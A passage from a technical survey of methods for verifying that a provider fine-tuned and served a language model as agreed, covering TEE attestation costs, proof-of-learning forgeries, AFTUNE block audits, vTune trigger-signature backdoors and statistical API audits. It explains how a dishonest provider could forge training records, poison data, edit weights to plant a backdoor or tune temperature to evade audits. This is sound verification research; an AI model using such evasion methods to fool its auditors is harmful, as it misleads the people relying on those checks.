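The last column differs from the percentages in the paper, which divide the added time by the total time, including hashing. By the paper's measure, the overhead of a single answer is 66 percent, although the answer takes almost three times as long with hashing. The two measures differ little for fine-tuning, where the increase is small. Two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, took 2.1 and 1.4 percent longer to fine-tune from disk.

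Nearly all the extra time for a single answer goes into hashing the 15 GB of weights, which the software does again for every report. Hashing took 27.2 seconds for one answer and 28.3 seconds for the session of 50 prompts, so hashing the text adds little time. The TDX quote and the GPU's report together took 0.75 seconds.

### Hashing the weights once

A service that answers thousands of questions with the same model does not need to hash it each time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that lets several parties question a model about one another's private data. The system hashes the weights of the base model and its adapter once at start-up and reuses the hash for every answer. Hashing took between 58 and 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

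The system also uses one hardware quote for many answers. At start-up, the software creates a signing key inside the TEE and obtains a quote that covers the key. It then uses the key to sign a receipt for each answer. A verifier checks the quote once and after that checks only the receipts. Each receipt covers the system prompt, the inputs, the model's hash and the output. Including the system prompt fills one gap in the PAL*M list, which has no entry for hidden instructions. Like that list, the receipt has no separate entry for the sampling rule.

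A rough formula shows the saving. Let W be the time to hash the weights, Q the time for one round of hardware evidence, and s the time to sign a receipt. A service that repeats everything spends W + Q on each answer. If it hashes once and then signs n answers, it spends

(W + Q)/n + s

per answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 27.17 seconds for W and 0.75 seconds for Q, and Duddu and He report about half a millisecond per party for signatures with the key inside the TEE. Putting these together gives an estimate for Llama-3.1-8B:

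| Answers per start-up | Added time per answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 s |
| 50 | 0.56 s |
| 1,000 | 0.03 s |
| 10,000 | 0.003 s |

In the 50-prompt session, each answer took about 4.5 seconds without the evidence. At 1,000 answers per start-up, the evidence would add less than 1 percent to that time.

The saving requires that the weights stay unchanged in protected memory after the software has hashed them, and that the software hash again whenever it loads a new model or adapter. The signing key also becomes a target, since anyone who extracted it could sign receipts for answers the model never produced.

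Some clients may prefer a hardware quote for their own answer. For them, Duddu and He spread one quote over a batch with a Merkle tree. With four clients, the software hashes each client's question and answer into a leaf, giving L_A, L_B, L_C and L_D, and combines them in pairs:

root = Hash(Hash(L_A, L_B), Hash(L_C, L_D))

One quote covers the root. The third client receives L_D and Hash(L_A, L_B), uses them with its own leaf to recompute the root, and compares the result with the quote, all without seeing anyone else's text. In a test with two to six parties, measurement and attestation with hardware quotes took 6 to 11 milliseconds per party.

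The paper also reports this overhead as a percentage of the time a full run of the system takes, for example 0.07 to 0.13 percent for hardware quotes in one application. A full run includes a separate model that checks every answer for leaks. Generating the answer takes 2 to 3 seconds, checking it takes 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it if the check finds a leak takes another 29.4 seconds. The percentages would be higher if they were measured against the time to generate the answer alone.

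### The cost of the protected hardware itself

All of these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the baselines also run inside one. For that overhead, Chantasantitam and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 study by Chrapek and colleagues, who ran Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on protected processors and protected GPUs. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that the processors ran short of memory bandwidth at the largest size, making protected GPUs necessary despite their higher purchase price. Duddu and He cite the Chrapek study and two others for an overhead of less than 7 percent.

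Other measurements of the overhead range from almost nothing to more than 60 percent. *Mind the Trust Gap*, a post by Biderman, Narayan and Ré from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports a result at the low end for a private chat service on an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *OpenPcc* (2026) compares an open-source service on TDX and an H100 with the same service without protection. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) used TDX and an H200, the H100's successor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested TDX with up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, switching protection on and off on the same machine.

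| Study | Workload | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biderman and colleagues | 32B model, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more latency |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8B model, batches of 4 to 16 | 4.6% slowdown |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3B model, batches of 4 to 16 | 28.5% slowdown |
| *OpenPcc* | 8B model, various batch and prompt sizes | Median of 6.7% for the first token, 3.8% for later ones |
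| Schambach and colleagues | 8B model, batches of 1 to 64 | Throughput overhead of 62.8%, falling to 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8B model, one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 72B model, one GPU, patched software | Median of 1.2%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229B model, four or eight GPUs, patched software | About 1.5% or 3% |

(B stands for billions of parameters. A batch is a group of requests that the GPU processes together.)

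Asad and Grunseid best explain the spread. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed in confidential mode, and the delays come from communication. Each message the processor sends to start work on the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 such messages at each step, in which the model adds one token to every answer in the batch. With protection, the step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, about 50 percent longer. If a larger model needed 45 milliseconds for a step, the same 2.3-millisecond delay would add only 5 percent. This fits Biderman and colleagues' finding that the overhead shrinks as models and inputs grow.

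The serving software normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the GPU has to wait for this copy, which accounts for the 34 to 39 percent loss with standard software. NVIDIA's patches move the copying so that it no longer makes the GPU wait. The software can also record a sequence of GPU commands and send them together, which removes most of the 12-microsecond delays.

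These effects probably explain much of the gap between the results of Schambach and colleagues and those of *OpenPcc*, although both tested a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU under TDX. The H200 test used 8-bit weights and the H100 test used 16-bit weights. Eight-bit weights make each step shorter, so a fixed delay adds proportionally more time. The two services also ran different serving programs, and the unprotected baseline for the H100 included a gateway's overhead, which makes the slowdown from protection look smaller. No one has run both set-ups under the same conditions.

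On the H200, the delay between tokens rose by 35.2 percent at the largest batch size, almost exactly the reported throughput overhead. This suggests the overhead figure means that the unprotected server was 35 percent faster than the protected one, so protection reduced throughput by about a quarter.

Studies have found different effects of large batches on overhead. Schambach and colleagues found that the overhead fell steadily up to a batch size of 64, while Biderman and colleagues found that it rose significantly from 32 upwards. With standard software, Asad and Grunseid found that it rose slightly, from 34 percent with 16 simultaneous requests to 39 percent with 64. A provider would have to measure the overhead of its own software before quoting a price.

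### Loading models, checking quotes and using many GPUs

Martinez Ibarra and colleagues found that unprotected GPUs had 45 to 70 percent more throughput than protected ones, while Biderman and colleagues found an overhead below 1 percent. The two groups tested different workloads. Biderman and colleagues timed queries to one model at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes the Martinez Ibarra test as batch serving in which the server swapped models in and out.

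Each swap sends a full set of weights through the encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB a second into a protected GPU and 51.6 GB a second into an unprotected one. At those speeds, the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B would take 4.3 seconds to load instead of 0.3. In another of their tests, large protected transfers reached about 10 GB a second, which would cut the load time to 1.5 seconds. A server that changes models every few minutes would have this delay at each change, whereas one that keeps a model in memory for days would have it only once.

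The difference matters for fine-tuning, because a provider may have hundreds of clients whose models each receive only a few questions an hour. Swapping whole models would be slow, and the software would have to hash each one again. LoRA makes both steps faster because the server only has to swap and hash a small adapter. The adapters that Duddu and He trained contain about 2.1 percent as many parameters as the model. At that ratio, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model would be roughly 0.3 GB, which the server could load in about a tenth of a second and hash in a little over half a second at the speeds above.

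Checking the hardware also takes time at the start of a session. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together, but they ran the verification service on the same machine and had to skip checking the quote's signature because their processor was a pre-production model. With Intel's online service, *OpenPcc* reports about 2 seconds, and Biderman and colleagues needed 2 to 6. A service can reuse the result for several minutes. In the *OpenPcc* design, the overhead falls to 22 milliseconds per request if 100 requests share one check, and to 3.6 milliseconds if 1,000 do.

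Protection adds more overhead to training on several GPUs than to answering. During training, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and in confidential mode they also encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that protection added 10 to 13 percent overhead to training on eight B200s, and attribute all of it to the encrypted exchanges.

PAL*M doesn't yet produce evidence for training spread over several machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, which is true of the models they tested but would not be true of the largest ones. They suggest that each machine could report on its own share of the dataset. The verifier could then multiply the partial hashes together to get the hash of the whole dataset, but they leave open how the verifier should deal with a machine that misbehaves.

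## Recording a fine-tuning run and recomputing samples of it

PAL*M needs a protected GPU with enough memory for the whole model. Replaying samples of a recorded run avoids this requirement, but works only if the provider can't fake the record with little effort.

### Early schemes and how they failed

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a record for disputes over stolen models and for training shared among untrusted workers. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps, and notes the data and settings used in between. The verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and obtains W′ₜ₊ₖ. To allow for nondeterminism, the verifier accepts the segment if

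distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ

for some tolerance δ. To save work, it repeats only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, because the designers expected forged records to contain unusually large jumps. They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included all the original authors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgery could take very little computation. In one attack, the forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the final weights, saves closely spaced points on it as checkpoints, and reports a tiny learning rate. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, and because the forged checkpoints are less than δ apart, the verifier's result agrees with the next checkpoint. The forged records passed even when the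 verifier repeated every segment. A second attack exploits the shortcut of checking only the largest updates. The forger makes five large, genuine updates in each pass and invents the rest, so a verifier that checks the five largest updates always picks the genuine ones.

A client that orders fine-tuning sets the learning rate, so the first attack would not work in that form. The second attack shows that the provider must not be able to predict what the verifier will check.

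Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences under the name proof-of-training-data. The first takes the choice of data order away from the trainer, who must derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here dᵢ is a record and r is a small random number the trainer picks. Changing one bit of one record completely changes the order of the records, so a trainer can't tailor records to the weights the model will have when it trains on them.

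The second defence uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For a record d and weights W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = average error on unseen records − error on d.

In an honest run, M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. In tests on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, checking for this peak exposed records that combined two runs, invented checkpoints placed between real ones, and segments where the trainer had skipped data. Testing 1 percent of the records took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

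The memorization test can't find secret extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which records to test. Repeating the right segment would reveal the addition, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few segments would escape detection. They say their method also misses inserted backdoors and small changes to the weights. *PoTS* (2025) makes a similar criticism of audits after training, and proposes checking individual steps, using only the model's final layers to save work.

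Both early schemes give the verifier the weights, so the hospital couldn't use them with a closed model.

### Dividing the run into blocks

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE, a system for clients who are not allowed to see the weights. The provider publishes the hash of the base model before it signs any contract. The client hashes its own dataset, and the two sides agree on the training settings.

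A language model applies its layers in sequence. Each layer passes numbers called activations to the next, and during training gradients flow back. AFTUNE treats a run as a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other, and cuts it into rectangular blocks. A block might cover four layers over eight steps.

The provider trains at close to full speed on its usual hardware and saves only what crosses the edges of the blocks:

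- at every step, the activations and gradients that pass between one group of layers and the next
- at the start and end of every group of steps, the weights and the optimizer's memory

AFTUNE saves the data at each block's edges but not its interior, which anyone with the edge data can recompute. The GPU splits each saved array into chunks and hashes them in parallel, and the CPU then hashes the list of chunk hashes. The provider sends these final hashes to the client as commitments and keeps the much larger arrays in its own storage.

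The client chooses which blocks to check only after it has received the commitments. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training has finished. If the client starts checking earlier, the provider can watch when the checks run and may learn which parts of the grid the client tends to check.

For each chosen block, the provider starts a TEE on an ordinary processor, and the client verifies its quote. The software inside then works through these steps:

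1. It loads the weights and optimizer memory from the start of the block and compares their hashes with the commitments.
2. For each training step in the block, it loads the recorded activations and gradients and checks their hashes too.
3. It runs the layers forward and backward, updates the weights, and compares its results with the recorded ones.

The hashes must match exactly, since stored data has no reason to change. The recomputed numbers can't match exactly, because the processor in the TEE and the GPU round differently. For a recorded array y and a recomputed array ŷ, the software therefore accepts the result if

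‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of an array and τ is a small tolerance. The client learns only whether the block passed. The TEE never holds more than one block, and 16 GB of protected memory was enough in the experiments.

### Why checks on single blocks add up

The provider computes the hashes itself, so a matching hash alone proves little. The hashes are useful because neighbouring blocks share the values at their boundary. The activations that leave layers 1 to 4 are the same array that enters layers 5 to 8, and the provider commits to that array once. Likewise, the weights at the end of step 8 are the weights at the start of step 9. The provider therefore can't give one version of those values to the first block and another to the second.

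Suppose the client checks every block. The first group of steps starts from weights whose hash the provider published before the contract, and the lowest layers start from records that the client has hashed. If the first block passes, its outputs are correct, apart from small numerical errors. These outputs are the inputs of the neighbouring blocks, so if those blocks pass, their outputs are also correct. The client can repeat this argument across the grid to trace the final weights back to its own data and the base model.

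A client that checks only a sample of blocks can miss a false one. For example, the provider might alter some weights at step 500 and compute everything afterwards honestly. The later blocks would pass, because they correctly continue from the altered weights that the provider committed to. Only a check of the block containing step 500 would fail, and the alteration would still affect the finished model.

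### How many blocks to check

Let N be the number of blocks, k the number the provider has altered, and m the number the client checks at random. The first check misses every altered block with probability (N − k)/N. One sound block is then out of the pool, so the second misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that the provider escapes is the product:

P(escape) = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

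With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them altered, and 10 checks, this is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35,

so the client catches the provider about 65 percent of the time. With 29 checks, the figure passes 95 percent. It hardly changes if the run is a hundred times longer, as long as a tenth of the blocks are still false.

With a single altered block, most of the product cancels:

999/1,000 × 998/999 × … × 990/991 = 990/1,000

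The client then has a 1 percent chance of detecting the change, the same as its sampling rate. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to check 950 of the 1,000 blocks.

Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for a run with Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 samples. They assume the provider knows the grid and confines its changes to as few blocks as possible. The coarser blocks cover four layers and eight steps. The finer blocks cover four layers and four steps in the poisoning rows, and two layers and eight steps in the rows on layers and weights.

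| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Detected, coarser blocks | Detected, finer blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% | – |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% | – |
| Poisons 10% of the data | 20% | 35.9% | 59.0% |
| Poisons 10% of the data, client checks only input blocks | 10% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
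| Changes 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

AFTUNE is therefore very good at catching a provider that saves money by training less. In the first section's example, the provider did a sixth of the agreed steps, so each random check would have about a five-in-six chance of landing on a false block. Five checks would all miss about once in 7,800 audits.

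Poisoned data is harder to find by uniform sampling. A provider can commit to the hash of a genuine record and then train on a different one, but recomputing the block where the record enters the model exposes the switch. A client worried about poisoning can check only these input blocks. The 10 percent in that row appears to be a share of the whole grid, which is enough to cover 13 or 14 of the 16 input blocks, so the detection rate is high because nearly all the input blocks are checked.

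A direct change to the weights at a single step is the hardest case, and it is enough to plant a backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried two published methods that do this by editing a few layers. Recomputing the edited blocks revealed large deviations in both cases, but a client would see them only if it happened to pick those blocks. A client that fears a malicious provider more than a lazy one therefore has to check most or all of the grid.

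### What the record costs

Smaller blocks improve detection but add to the cost of the record. These are the measurements for 2,048 samples:

| Model | Block size | Training time | Increase | Storage | Time to check one block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No record | 62.8 s | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 85.7 s | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 74.0 s | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |
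| Qwen3-14B | No record | 114.9 s | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |

Storage grows in proportion to the number of samples. A run on 50,000 samples is 24.4 times as long, so with the larger blocks it would need about 3.2 TB for Llama and 4.4 TB for Qwen. The hospital's job, with three passes over 100,000 records, would need about 19 TB even with the smaller model. The provider would have to keep it all until the hospital had finished its checks.

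These figures are for SGD, a simple optimizer that stores no extra values. AdamW, which is more common for language models, stores two for every weight. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, it raised the overhead for Llama from 21 to 33 percent and the storage from 146.2 GB to 206.6 GB. LoRA's savings are limited because it shrinks the saved weights but not the activations and gradients, which take up most of the space. Llama still needed 114.8 GB for 2,048 samples with LoRA, and training took 16 percent longer.

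Checking takes far longer than training. The Llama run with the larger blocks has roughly 70 blocks, and checking them one after another would take about an hour and a half, while the training took just over a minute. The provider can check many blocks at once on separate TEEs, without GPUs. Checking a sample of 29 blocks would take about 37 minutes on a single TEE.

The storage figures also assume that the provider can rerun training exactly, which is not always possible. By default, AFTUNE hashes the weights and optimizer memory at every boundary between groups of steps but stores them at only one boundary in eight. To check a block without a stored starting point, the provider has to rerun the training from the last stored boundary. The TEE then compares the hash of the result with the commitment. The hashes match only if the rerun reproduces the original bit for bit, which requires deterministic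 software and the same hardware configuration.

Some layers contain operations with no deterministic version. AFTUNE can put these layers in their own blocks and store their weights at every boundary. Doing this for all of Llama-3.1-8B, at about 15 GB per copy, would add roughly 105 GB to the 131.3 GB in the table.

### What the tolerance lets through

A tolerance lets a dishonest provider make small changes undetected, as the attacks on proof-of-learning showed. Jin and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or flip the model's answer to one chosen input. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, these changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the numerical errors of honest recomputation, so a client can set τ between the two.

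This experiment measured one change made all at once. It did not test whether a provider could push the weights slightly in the same direction in thousands of successive blocks, staying within the tolerance each time.

AFTUNE can also check a model's answers. It treats a request as a single step with no backward pass and records the activations between groups of layers. With groups of four layers, recording raised the response time of Llama-3.1-8B from 341 to 355 milliseconds and took 0.84 MB of storage per request. Checking one block took 12.5 seconds. As with PAL*M, a shared hash of the weights links this record to the fine-tuning run.

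For inference, however, bfloat16 is too imprecise. Honest recomputation produced errors about as large as the changes to the activations that an attacker needs to alter the model's prediction. A client would have to choose between a tolerance that lets some attacks through and one that rejects honest answers. Jin and colleagues point out that the attack is difficult in practice because the attacker would have to solve an optimization problem while the user waits for a reply, but they don't count this as a security guarantee.

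With the 32-bit format float32, the errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, and Jin and colleagues treat it as the minimum for checking inference. This is a serious burden for a provider, because float32 weights take twice as much memory as bfloat16 weights, and the services in the previous section ran their models with 16-bit or even 8-bit weights.

### Sketching the weights at every step

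*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a different record, intended to let researchers prove how they trained the models in their papers. The software makes an entry for every update. To keep this fast, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the smaller product, called a sketch, instead of hashing all the weights. It also hashes the data for each update and replays randomly chosen updates during the run.

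A forger could look for a weight change that leaves the sketch the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change almost certainly can't be confined to a few weights, and they argue that replay is more likely to catch a change spread over many. Keeping the record slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent.

The trust assumption is harder to accept. AFTUNE relies on a TEE for its replays, whereas the practical version of this system relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, copy its code or modify it without invalidating the record. A hospital that distrusts its provider would have to believe that the provider can't reverse-engineer software running on its own machine.

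### Making two runs match exactly

Exact reproducibility would remove the need for a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, try to achieve it when an auditor repeats a training run on a different type of GPU. The trainer calculates in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the direction of any rounding that could differ between the GPUs, so that the auditor can round the same way. For a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, these records took up 18 MB per training step.

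Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, instead worked out how NVIDIA's chips round and in what order they add. Their software exactly reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, for three generations of GPU and for 16-bit and 8-bit formats. AFTUNE's checks also run on ordinary processors, so this could in principle replace the tolerance with an exact match. For that, the software would also have to reproduce every other operation in the model and run fast enough.

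*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses exact reproducibility to avoid needing a TEE. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all return the same weights. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the client, uses a two-phase process to find out who is wrong.

In the first phase, both providers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers rerun the training just before that checkpoint, sending more closely spaced hashes, and repeat this until only one training step remains. In the second phase, they send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the providers had the same inputs but different outputs, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed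 to run the model.

If the providers save 20 checkpoints at each level, a dispute makes each of them repeat

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of the job, or about 5 percent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints would take up a few hundred gigabytes.

An honest provider wins every dispute, but only if honest runs on different hardware produce results that match bit for bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes the results match by fixing the order of floating-point additions. Because this uses the GPU less efficiently, LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126 percent longer, and inference took 98 percent longer. If two providers each fine-tune the model this way, they use about 4.5 times the computation of one ordinary run in total. This is still far less than a cryptographic proof of training would need, which Arun and colleagues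 estimate at no less than 10,000 times the computation of the job itself. RepOps supports only float32 and a single GPU.

If every provider cheats in the same way, no dispute arises and the client accepts a false result. The providers must therefore be independent, which they may not be if they rent machines in the same data centre. Every provider also receives the starting weights. The scheme could suit a client that fine-tunes an open-weight model, but the developer of the hospital's closed model is unlikely to hand its weights to a competitor.

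### Testing from outside

The hospital can also test the finished model without any record of the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called vTune, in which the client plants a harmless backdoor in its own data. The client copies about 0.5 percent of its examples, then adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied question and an unlikely signature phrase to the start of the answer. After fine-tuning, it sends the model about ten questions with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears.

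A provider that never trained on the data would have to guess the signature. If a guess succeeds with probability at most p, the chance of at least r successes in n questions follows from the binomial distribution:

P(at least r) ≤ Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = r to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The signature is long and unusual, so p is tiny. Across seven datasets, Zhang and colleagues calculated chances of around 10⁻⁴⁰. The models usually learned the signature well, but one produced it only 36 percent of the time after training on Japanese news summaries. The planted records had little effect on how well the models did their normal tasks. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the signature every time.

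vTune needs no special hardware and no help from the provider, so it works with closed models. A pass shows that the provider trained on at least some of the client's data, but says little about how much. All the planted records share one trigger and one signature, and in a test on a dataset of recipes, five of them were enough to teach the response. A provider that trained on a random tenth of 10,000 records would include about five of the 50 planted ones, and might well pass.

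For several datasets, a single pass through the data was also enough. The provider in the first section's example, which made one pass over half the records, would have trained on about half of the planted records and would probably pass the test. A failed test would still be useful to the hospital, because it may mean that the provider delivered the base model under another name.

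## Checking answers by re-running them

vTune can show that a provider trained on the hospital's data, but it can't show which model wrote a particular letter. A verifier with a copy of the weights can check this directly by running the model on the same question and comparing the results. The difficulty is that an honest provider's answer may not match.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

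(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A large model performs billions of additions for each token, and the GPU splits long sums into parts that it computes in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Serving software often chooses a different kernel when the batch size changes. The hospital's question can therefore get slightly different scores at noon, when the server is busy, than at night. GPU generations also differ in how their circuits group the numbers they add.

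These differences usually have no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this happens even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers.

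### Order effects and true randomness

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes between order effects that a verifier can reproduce and true randomness. In most kernels, the hardware, software and batch size determine the order of additions. The exception is atomic addition, in which many parts of the GPU add to one total, each as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on tiny timing differences that nobody can reconstruct.

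Cankaya tested unmodified versions of two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The only true randomness came from certain kernels that unpack integer-quantized weights. All other repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same GPU model. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their text never did.

A provider can therefore make its answers exactly reproducible by recording five things:

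- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the quantized form it serves
- how it divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and the provider can record it as one whole number per step. If the server processes new prompts and half-finished answers together, the provider also has to record which is which and the length of each.

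The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates each rounding step of an NVIDIA chip. Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model whose layers each have two main parts, a feed-forward block and an attention block. The emulator exactly predicted every value in a feed-forward block on the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. For a 4,000-token input, it also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in an attention block.

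Those results used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of kernels. Most software uses the closed library cuBLAS, which is harder to predict. On an H100 with a 100-token input, cuBLAS chose a proprietary kernel, and 37.9 percent of the values in one matrix product differed from the prediction. With inputs of 250 tokens or more, all the values matched. Cankaya validated the complete model only on the A100, with short inputs. The work covers only inference, and some kernels used in training still rely on atomic additions.

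Emulation is slow, but the verifier can check a random sample, as with AFTUNE's blocks. If a provider falsifies 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. By Cankaya's estimates, recomputing 3,200 typical requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors. Emulating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many.

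### What deterministic serving costs

A provider can avoid recording batch sizes by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These are usually slower. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, another serving program.

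The slowdown can be much larger when only some clients want determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own system, reports only 1.8 percent more latency on GPUs of the H100's generation. *CoRun* (2026) avoids batch-invariant kernels by padding the work so that the GPU always processes it in the same shapes. This gave 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference and worked best when every request needed a deterministic answer.

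A deterministic mode may still fail an exact check. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch size, how the software split long prompts, and whether it reused stored results. It also compared processing a token as part of an existing text with generating it. Both modes produced mismatched scores. The last comparison matters because a verifier normally processes the finished answer in one pass, whereas the provider generated it token by token.

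### Checks that need only the text

A verifier who can't get a seed or any record from the provider can still compare many answers statistically with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. They collect answers from the API and from the reference model, then compute

(similarity within the API's answers) + (similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups).

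The test measures similarity by comparing answers position by position. The result is close to zero if both groups of answers come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the Llama services they audited.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one API answer for each prompt and typically 100 answers from the reference model. It scores them all with the reference model and finds the API answer's rank among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks suggests that the API is running a different model.

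Both tests have trouble with a provider that diverts only some requests. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, neither ever caught a 10 percent diversion with 200 requests, once the auditors had set the thresholds to tolerate a wide range of honest settings. The API-TAIL method did better, but its success depended on the substitute. These are its detection rates for a 10 percent diversion from Qwen3.8-27B:

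| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model of the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Model from another family | 100% | 100% |

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU.

A dishonest provider can also adapt to evade detection. Such audits commonly use cross-entropy, the reference model's average surprise per token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. Detection based on cross-entropy then fell almost to chance. Providers can make such adjustments because many different texts are plausible answers from the same model.

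### Checks with the weights and the seed

The random seed removes most of that room. Serving programs such as vLLM draw a token by adding random noise to each score and picking the highest total:

zᵢ = scoreᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Choosing tokens this way gives each one the same probability as the sampling rule in the first section. The seed fixes all the gᵢ, so a verifier who has the seed can regenerate them.

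Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, uses this to check an answer. The verifier first passes the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position at once. Suppose a discharge letter begins "The patient was discharged", the temperature is 1, and the verifier computes these values for the next token:

| Candidate | Score | Noise | Total |
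| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| home | 5.10 | 0.20 | 5.30 |
| today | 4.90 | 0.35 | 5.25 |
| early | 3.00 | 1.10 | 4.10 |

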